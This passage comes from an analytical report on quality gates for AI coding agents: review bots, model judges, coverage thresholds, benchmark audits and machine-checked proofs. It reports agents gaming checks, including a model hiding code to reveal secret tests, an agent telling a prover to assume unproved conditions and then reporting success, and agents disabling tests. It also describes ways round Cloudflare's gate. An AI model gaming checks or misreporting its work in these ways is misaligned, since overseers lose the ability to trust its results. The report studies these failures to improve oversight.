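The last row resembles a mechanical condition, but the coordinator can relabel or drop a critical finding before the row applies. "A pattern of risk" isn't defined by a number either. Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't hold it up.

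No row covers a missing report, although the system stops most reviewers after five minutes and ends any session that produces no output for 60 seconds. The table would need such a row to block a release when a report is missing. The system also switches to an older model from the same family when the usual one is overloaded. This keeps reviews running, but two changes reviewed on the same afternoon may get reviewers of different quality.

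### Small changes and skipped files

The depth of a review depends mostly on the size of the change:

| Change | Agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 lines and 20 files | Coordinator and one general reviewer | $0.20 |
| At most 100 lines and 20 files | Four, including code quality and documentation | $0.67 |
| Anything larger, or any file that looks security-related | All of the specialists | $1.68 |

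A file counts as security-related if its path suggests it, for example if it is in a folder called `auth` or `crypto`. This check takes little compute but is only a rough guide to harm. If an author agent deletes the one line that checks who owns an invoice, and the file is in a folder called `billing`, the change counts as trivial and no security specialist reads it. The coordinator also runs on a cheaper model for trivial changes.

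Before the agents start, the system excludes lock files, copies of outside code, and compressed scripts from review. It also excludes files whose first few lines contain a marker of generated code, except for database migrations, which can change how a company stores its data.

One of those markers is `/* eslint-disable */`, a comment that turns off a JavaScript linter. Programmers also put it in hand-written files, so an author agent that added it to silence a few warnings could take the whole file out of review without intending to cheat. A gate that computed review coverage after this filtering would still report 100 percent.

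### Overrides and replies

In Cloudflare's system, a human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass". The system checks for this comment before it starts the review, so a team can release an urgent fix even if the model provider is down. This waiver is sensible because a person must invoke it and Cloudflare tracks each use.

Replying to a finding is easier. When a developer pushes new commits, the coordinator receives its previous comments and their status. It closes the findings the developer has fixed and repeats those that remain. If the developer has replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged", it treats the finding as resolved. If the reply is "I disagree", the coordinator reads the argument and either resolves the finding or argues back.

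Cloudflare describes no exception for critical findings and no limit on who may reply. The author of a change, including an agent with permission to comment, could apparently clear a block with a two-word reply, and this would not count as a "break glass" override. Bernstein's protocol has a similar weakness, but it does call for a short reason.

### A month of reviews

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 reviews each. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost an average of $1.19 each, or about $156,000 in total. Engineers used the emergency "break glass" override 288 times, equivalent to 0.6 percent of merge requests.

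Cloudflare is proudest of that last figure, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Engineers have little reason to override a review that approved their change, so it would be more useful to compare overrides with the number of blocked merge requests, which the company doesn't give. The 288 overrides would be nearly 10 percent of 3,000 blocks, but 96 percent of 300.

The company does break the findings down by reviewer:

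| Reviewer | Critical findings | All findings | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 74,898 | 8.6% |
| Security | 484 | 11,985 | 4.0% |
| Release | 19 | 745 | 2.6% |
| Engineering standards | 224 | 9,654 | 2.3% |
| Documentation | 155 | 26,432 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 14,615 | 0.4% |
| AGENTS.md | 18 | 6,878 | 0.3% |

Cloudflare claims that the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4 percent, but in its own table the code quality reviewer's proportion is more than twice as high. The code quality reviewer also produced 87 percent of all the critical findings in the table. If warnings are counted too, security's proportion is slightly higher, at 51 percent against 49. The mistake could mislead a team deciding which reviewers to drop.

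The rows add up to 145,207 findings, but the company gives a total of 159,103. There is no row for the general reviewer for small changes, which may explain the difference.

Cloudflare says that the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy", but it reports no measure of missed defects or false alarms. It names some weaknesses, including timing-dependent bugs and changes that break other systems. The average of 1.2 findings per review is weak evidence of accuracy. The prompts tell reviewers to report less, so a low count could result from leaving out either noise or real defects.

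### A judge behind fixed checks

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, from December 2025, describes a gate that starts with mechanical checks and ends with a model. The company uses agents to maintain thousands of software components. It worries most about changes that pass every automated check but do the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot them among so many pull requests.

The mechanical checks cover formatting, building and testing. The system chooses which to run based on the files it finds, and the author agent sees only a general "verify" tool that returns the relevant errors. The checks run again before the agent opens a pull request, and a failure blocks the request. They currently run on only one type of machine, so they don't cover the company's iPhone apps.

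Spotify added a model judge because some agents did more than the prompt asked, such as refactoring code or disabling tests that failed erratically. The judge receives the original prompt and the proposed change, and looks for anything outside the request. It has refused about a quarter of the thousands of sessions it has reviewed. The agent corrects its work in half of those cases, which leaves roughly one session in eight blocked.

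The company hasn't yet evaluated the judge, so these rates can't show how often it is right. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the bad sessions. A refusal rate of 25 percent then fits quite different situations:

| False alarms on sound sessions | Sessions that were bad | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 69% |
| 20% | 8% | 27% |

The corrections don't prove that the refusals were right, because an agent may also rewrite a sound change to satisfy a mistaken judge. Still, the judge answers a narrow question, and model judges did best on narrow questions in the experiments. Reading 100 of the refusals would give a fair estimate of how many were right.

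### A release gate with five thresholds

A gate can also test a finished application. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a chatbot that answers marketing questions, which was still in internal testing. After every merge, the gate ran a bank of questions through the new version and calculated five metrics. The bank grew from 59 to 133 questions over four weeks, though a few runs used smaller sets.

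| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered without a recorded problem | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research follow-ups that kept the context | At least 90% | Always 100% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cited a source when they needed one | At least 80% | 50–100% |

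The gate promotes a version that meets all five thresholds, rejects one if any figure falls below 70 percent of its threshold, and holds any other version for human review. In 38 runs, it promoted 36 versions, rejected two and held none. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. So four of the five thresholds never changed a decision.

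Maiorano finds that without the citation threshold, the gate would have promoted both severe failures. This is partly circular, since they count as severe only because they missed that threshold by so much. The observation that no promoted version led to a later rejection has the same problem, because the gate itself made the later decisions. Also, the citation measure checks only for signs of a source, not whether the source supports the answer.

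A separate check with people is more informative. Two people and a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of these and passed 40. For the two people, the published agreement rates imply the following counts:

| | Rejected, of 40 that the gate passed | Rejected, of 20 that the gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 6 |
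| Second person | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 7 |

The second person rejected 10 percent of each group, so their verdicts were unrelated to the gate's. One reason is that the gate had failed 16 of the 20 answers for being slow and the other four for internal routing errors, neither of which was visible in the text. Among the answers the gate had passed, Gemini flagged invented features, truncated replies, stock answers to specific questions and replies in the wrong language.

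Maiorano concludes that the two kinds of check complement each other, which seems right. But the people and the model also rejected 10 to 23 percent of the answers that the gate had passed, so a version could meet all five thresholds and still give many poor answers.

The pseudocode that Maiorano offers for reuse mistakenly treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time. It would reject any version that responds in under 10.5 seconds and hold any other that responds in under 15, so it would have promoted none of the 38. The real gate evidently worked differently. A team that copied this code would notice the mistake within a day, but a reversed comparison in a condition that rarely affects the result could go unnoticed for months.

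### Twice the output with less human review

These companies report on systems they built themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of a software company that shared its records but took no part in the analysis. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

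Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of all pull requests were labelled as AI-written. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

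Review changed even more than output:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With a human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the total number of pull requests also grew by a factor of 3.1. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none. The number without human review therefore rose about ninefold, although an AI reviewer probably read most of them.

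He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality to suggest that more defects got through. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. The company's records don't show whether those fixes repaired old code or the new AI-written code. Someone has to notice a defect before anyone can undo the change that caused it, so if fewer people read the code, the rate of undone changes may stay low partly for that reason. He and colleagues acknowledge that such measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

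Human review declined for both AI-written and other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review, but took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. There were far too many pull requests for people to keep up with.

Open-source data fits this explanation fairly well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. About 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use were reviewed by someone other than their author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific accounts may produce most of it.

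The review rate fell below 30 percent for accounts the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. But that group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests. So part of the difference may come from who these people are and the kind of work they do.

### Review coverage and later defects

Many release rules require a review of every changed file. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined whether such coverage is associated with fewer defects after release. They used three open-source projects: Qt (a toolkit for building applications), VTK (3D graphics) and ITK (image analysis). They divided four releases into components and counted the defects each project fixed in the six months after a release. People wrote and reviewed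 the code, so the results may not apply to agents.

The analysis allowed for other causes of defects, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. Higher review coverage was associated with fewer later defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but there was no significant association in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one later defect in a typical component if people had reviewed less than 60 percent of its changes. But McIntosh and colleagues rounded every prediction up to a whole number, so "one defect" could mean a prediction of 0.1.

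Complete coverage was no guarantee. In Qt 5.0.0, 87 percent of the components with later defects had complete coverage. That looks damning until one notices that 90 percent of all the components did. Dividing one set of published counts by the other gives a clearer picture:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
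| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Full review looks very useful in Qt 5.1.0 and harmful in ITK. The ITK result probably reflects how little some components had changed. Only eight of the project's 352 changes lacked a review, so many of the other 93 components may have had no changes, and therefore few new defects. A company that compared its reviewed and unreviewed files without accounting for how much each had changed could overestimate or underestimate the value of review.

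McIntosh and colleagues then examined how thorough the reviews were, using only fully reviewed components, which excluded VTK because it had too few. In all three remaining releases, components later had more defects if people had approved many of their changes without discussion. Approval by the author alone was associated with more defects in Qt 5.0.0, as was approval at more than 200 lines an hour in Qt 5.1.0. The effect could be large. A Qt 5.0.0 component whose authors had approved at least 84 percent of their own changes was predicted to have five defects.

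This doesn't prove that discussion prevents defects. In Qt, the components with the least discussion included some that only kept old programs working, and the team may have neglected those in other ways too. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, later found that reviewers' expertise also mattered, but their study used the same three projects, so it isn't an independent replication.

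The measures don't transfer well to agents. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would get through only 12 lines in the time Cloudflare's median review takes. Agents can also produce any amount of discussion, so they could satisfy a rule requiring comments whether or not they had read the code carefully. The findings are more relevant to the people who still review code. At the company He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Approval without comment was one of the warning signs in Qt and ITK.

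### Test coverage and fault detection

Some release rules also set a minimum for test coverage, such as the 80 percent in Sonar's gate for agents. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether tests with higher coverage detect more faults. They drew 31,000 random subsets, each with at least three tests, from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They also made thousands of faulty versions of each program, called mutants, through small edits such as reversing a condition.

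Among sets of tests of the same size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was generally low to moderate. Larger sets run more code and also detect more faults, so the correlation was higher when set size was ignored, between 0.79 and 0.95. Controlling for size reduced it from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for Joda Time, which handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than counting the lines that ran.

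Inozemtseva and Holmes advise developers to use coverage to find untested code but not as a target. A coverage threshold can still be useful in a gate, because the gate doesn't hold the number of tests constant. An author who honestly meets the threshold will usually write more tests, and more tests detect more faults.

An author can raise coverage with tests that run code without checking anything. Some of the tests for HSQLDB, a database, ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it, so test sets with higher coverage tended to detect a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran. As far as the study shows, the developers who wrote those tests had no coverage gate to satisfy. An author agent that needs to raise coverage from 74 to 80 percent has a stronger reason to write such tests.

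*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, compares the test suites of many projects and finds that simple line coverage predicts detection better than stricter kinds of coverage do. This seems to contradict the other study's finding, but the two studies made different comparisons. A project with 90 percent coverage may well have better tests than a project with 40 percent, but it doesn't follow that raising one project's coverage by ten points will improve its tests by the same amount. Using a coverage threshold as a gate relies on that assumption.

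Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later developed a method for estimating how likely a set of tests that meets a target is to detect a given fault. All of this work depends on how well the artificial faults represent real ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes also discarded up to 35 percent of a program's mutants because the full set of tests couldn't detect them, assuming that such mutants don't change the program's behaviour. Some of them may instead have been faults that the developers' tests miss.

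They suggest that the share of mutants detected might be a better measure than coverage. A gate could compute this share mechanically, although it would have to run the tests many times. Tests that run code without checking its results would then add nothing to the score.

### Comparisons that the records lack

Even with detailed logs, it is hard to decide what a reviewer contributed. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) followed an AI review system at the Japanese company GA technologies for 65 days. The system turns human reviewers' old comments into rules, and one of its AI reviewers names the rule behind each finding. Of 464 rules that had a chance to apply, this reviewer named 259, and 94 led to a comment with a recorded code change.

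Even those 94 are hard to interpret. The log linked 190 comments to a code change, but 58 of them shared a line with another reviewer's comment that also had a recorded change, so the developer might have made the edit anyway. Of 79 comments that named a rule from a sample of 12, 45 didn't ask for a change. Asada and colleagues conclude that counting how often the system names a rule doesn't show what the rule is worth. The same caution applies to Cloudflare's 159,103 findings.

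To measure what a gate adds, a company needs to compare work that went through it with similar work that didn't. He and colleagues had such a comparison for output, because some developers never adopted AI tools and others adopted them at different times. They had none for the decline in human review, which happened across the whole company, so they can't tell what would have happened to quality without it. Cloudflare had 5,169 repositories in its system. If it had introduced the reviewers a few months later in a randomly chosen half of them, it could have compared incidents in the two groups with little extra effort.

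Companies also choose what to publish. Cloudflare, Spotify and Asada and colleagues all report on systems that they built and still run, and Maiorano tested his own gate. This doesn't make their figures wrong, and the last two are quite open about weaknesses. But a company that abandons its gate after poor results has little reason to write about it. Contrast Security is unusual in having published an account of its failed run.

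Defect counts also depend on how long defects have had to appear. McIntosh and colleagues waited six months, whereas Cloudflare published its figures 11 days after the last review in them. If half of all defects came to light within six months, and each remaining defect was equally likely to surface in any given month, only about 11 percent would appear in the first month. Security flaws may take much longer, since the code can work normally until somebody attacks it.

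## What people find when they re-examine work that passed

In several studies, people judged work after an automatic check had ruled on it, a second check that company records usually lack. They found that the automatic check had passed some bad work and rejected some good work, though they also made some mistakes themselves.

### Patches that pass their tests

A change to an open-source project usually has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know where each patch came from.

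The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises 34 percent to 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. With only 47 patches, the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which would put an adjusted rate of 50 percent between about 43 and 63 percent. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

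The maintainers refused some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards. Others had more serious faults, because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches that failed at the main task.

These agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. A review loop provides this feedback, so its share of unacceptable patches may be much lower than half. METR also expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

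The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old, but tests also miss faults in a later model's work. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) checked patches by Claude Opus 4.8 against formal specifications of the intended behaviour. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test gave a wrong result for some input.

### Research that ran correctly and answered little

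In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that, unlike a bug fix, nobody could write tests for. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

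The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce the results. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One agent, for example, tested a few signals inside a model, found none that helped, and concluded that no helpful signal existed.

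A gate that checked whether the experiments ran and the results could be reproduced would probably have passed both papers. A page count would have stopped them, since each ran onto a tenth page and the limit was nine. The set-up included one fixed condition, 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but a subagent could waive it by rating the exploration sufficient. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

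The agents had model reviewers assess their drafts in about fifteen rounds, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviewers named many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This doesn't show that the model reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that refused everything would have done equally well.

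Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and each reviewer had already answered the question in another way. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and found mostly the same failings.

### Tests that reject correct work

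Automatic checks also block sound work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

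In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. In one problem, the task is to make a tool use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

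The 59.4 percent is a share of only the problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited problems may contain more. Even 16 percent is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. METR's maintainers found a lower rate of false blocks. They reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one, though a sample that small is compatible with a rate of up to 19 percent.

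Faulty tests can also favour models that remember the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled this from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the 731. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, which could be too low because neither group checked the tasks the filter didn't flag.

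Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The best models now score 80.3 percent on this benchmark. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70 percent from those alone, and would need about 10 more points from broken tasks to match the best models.

OpenAI has some interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures. Its first audit also covered only problems that its model tended to fail, so it was bound to find mostly false blocks. METR's maintainers looked mainly at patches that had passed and found mostly false passes.

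### Three scores from the same runs

A judgement can largely determine a number that looks mechanical. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

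METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The first row is METR's standard method, but METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. As with severity labels, the calculation is fixed, but people had to decide what counts as cheating and how to treat it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

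A company that reports its gate's pass rate faces the same choice. Suppose that out of 100 changes, 60 pass without tampering, 20 fail, and 20 pass after the author agent tampered with the tests. The pass rate is 60 percent if tampering counts as failure, 75 percent if the company leaves those changes out of the count, and 80 percent if nobody checks for tampering. Counting tampering as failure is the sensible choice for releases, but it works only when somebody detects the tampering.

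### What a mechanical gate cannot check

Most of these errors occurred because nobody had turned the relevant question into a condition before the check ran. Some questions can become conditions once a person has noticed the problem, but others are hard to express as a fixed rule.

A gate can't check whether the request was the right one. Kirgis and colleagues required a finished paper and gave the agents no way to decline, which they think may have pushed one agent towards writing up a negative result. A gate could check that the paper existed and was nine pages long, but it couldn't detect that the agent would have done better to drop the paper and start again.

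A mechanical release condition also misses requirements that nobody wrote down. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, a function in a mathematics library omits a root of an equation. The project's original change fixed three reported problems with that function, but the benchmark's description covers only one. A condition based on the description would release a patch that fixes only that problem, while the project's own tests would reject it. People found the mismatch only by comparing the description with the original change.

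Automated checks can partly assess how well a change fits the wider system. METR's maintainers refused some patches that solved the issue but broke other code, which more thorough tests might have caught. They refused others because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. A linter can enforce a standard that someone has written as a pattern, but it can't judge whether future maintainers will understand the design.

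An agent can also cause harm that the tests don't check for. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. This didn't affect whether the experiments ran. A scanner for secrets would probably have found the token, but only if someone had thought to add one to the rule.

Finally, a gate's evidence may be complete, recent and tied to the right version, but still misleading about how the agent produced the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, as in Cursor's audit.

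### Proof and the specification problem

A machine-checked proof is the strongest mechanical condition available for software. Someone writes a specification, which states in formal logic what a program must do, and an agent writes a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted program called a kernel then checks every step of the proof. Unless the kernel has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs.

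A perfect checker makes retries harmless. In Iyengar's formula for repeated drafts, its false acceptance rate f is zero, so a/s equals 1 and more attempts add no false passes. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 retry up to 30 times on each of 4,257 lemmas, or small theorems, from a library for reasoning about concurrent programs. It proved all of them, 79 percent on the first attempt. The proof that took the most retries, 28, is as valid as the rest.

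The kernel alone wasn't enough, because an agent that can edit the file could delete a lemma or replace it with a weaker one, and the file would still pass. Kan and colleagues therefore also checked that every lemma was still there and unchanged, and blocked commands that skip a proof or assume its conclusion. They could do this because experts had already written the lemmas. Most software teams start from a request in ordinary language, which somebody has to translate into formal statements.

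One issue in *SWE-Proof* shows how a translation can go wrong. A plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the limits of the plot from a simplified set of points. The correct specification has two parts, given here for the horizontal direction only:

- for every point v, xmin ≤ vₓ ≤ xmax
- some point a has aₓ = xmin, and some point b has bₓ = xmax

The first part requires the limits to include every point, and the second requires them to fit tightly. Without the second part, an agent could set the limits to minus one million and plus one million. The proof would still be valid, but the user would see a histogram too small to read.

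Ma, Mikek and colleagues found that incomplete specifications of this sort were the usual failure. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1 percent of the issues with a correct specification and 85.0 percent without one. When it wrote its own, it did no better than without one. They report that 56 percent of its specifications passed their audit, but also that 92 percent of those for unresolved issues and 51 percent of those for resolved issues failed. If these figures describe the same set, they are inconsistent, because the overall failure rate would have to be at least 51 percent, not the 44 percent implied by the pass rate.

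Programs can test a specification to some extent. *SWE-Proof* rejects one if the unrepaired code also satisfies it, or if it misses too many small errors deliberately introduced into the correct code. In the histogram example, the first test wouldn't expose the missing half of the specification, because the old code left points outside the limits and so fails the half that is present. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark on which running specifications on examples caught errors that a model judge had missed. But *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a specification can be well formed and still express the wrong relation. Ma, Mikek and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches what somebody meant in ordinary language.

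The same problem occurs in larger systems. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes about 78,000 lines of security software, nearly all of it by AI agents. A tool confirmed all 49,280 of the conditions that it had to prove, but the software still contained real defects. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys:

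required: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session ID)

written: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session ID)

Every proof passed and the initial handshake worked, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it.

Another routine encoded messages correctly only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. According to Philipp's table, the proofs for that module ruled out only run-time errors such as overflow and didn't specify the correct output, although he calls the error a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Formally verified" can therefore mean different things, so a release rule should name the property that the proof has to cover. Even a full proof of correct output wouldn't show whether an attacker can learn a secret from the program's running time, so Philipp added separate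 timing tests.

Agents also tried to get around the proof tool. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp's team caught this in review and banned the instruction. The agent later excluded parts of the code from proof. It wasn't practical for the team to ban all exclusions, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, needs them.

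### How reliable the human judges are

If a gate leaves these questions to people, their judgement needs the same scrutiny. The evidence that they approve work too quickly is mostly indirect. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) remeasured 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Only 18 met the paper's criterion for improvement, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse. For 17 of 28 changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had helped. Some of those tests may only have checked that nothing broke. Even so, the maintainers apparently merged several changes whose claimed speedups would have been refuted by measurement.

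*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that when developers accept AI code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that the code does what they wanted. This overlooks that someone has to check the specification too, and a person in a hurry can approve it as quickly as they would approve code.

Careful reviewers also disagree. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Changed standards or the lack of the usual automated checks may explain some of these refusals, but METR attributes part of the disagreement to subjective judgement. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the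 review had been rerun.

Those two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 25 percent of papers and they disagree on 25 percent, each has accepted 12.5 percent that the other rejected, which is half of the papers it accepted. Committees that chose at random would have agreed on 62.5 percent, so 75 percent agreement is only 12.5 percentage points better than chance.

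Gates that release most work have the same problem. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders agree on 90 percent of cases, although chance alone would produce 82 percent. Corrected for chance, their agreement is only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two reviewers who approve everything agree completely, regardless of the work's quality.

Several reviewers can also miss the same fault. Three experts independently examined each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it, but at least 82 flawed problems remained. The later auditors had an advantage because they could study problems that a model had repeatedly failed.

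### Sampling and clear criteria

Sampling mainly helps by making review less rushed. A person with ten hours a week for 200 changes can spend three minutes on each, or half an hour on each of a random sample of 20. The other 180 then go out without human review, so the sample measures how well the gate works but doesn't protect users from most individual mistakes. A team can reduce that risk by always reviewing certain changes, such as those that affect payments or access rights.

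A random sample is less useful for measuring how well reviewers detect defects. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2 percent of the work is defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set with 40 known defects would give a much steadier figure, though the team would have to weight the results to reflect how rare defects are in ordinary work.

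Adding reviewers reduces disagreement only slowly. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 32 percent chance of wrongly refusing an acceptable patch. A majority of three would still refuse it 24 percent of the time, and a majority of five 19 percent. Making the question clearer may take less work. METR's maintainers also rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. The human patches averaged 90 percent, and about 85 percent of them scored at least 80. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about the final details, although 80 percent progress is also an easier standard than acceptance.

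In its second audit, OpenAI trained the engineers on categories of fault and on difficult cases. Each engineer formed an independent view from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading the automatic analysis. They then had to support their labels with concrete evidence and refer disagreements for further review. The audit had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much these steps helped, and the engineers' count still differed from the agents' by 49 tasks. But people checking a sample of released changes could easily adopt the same reading order. Reading the request and the code before the model's findings gives them a better chance of noticing what the model missed.
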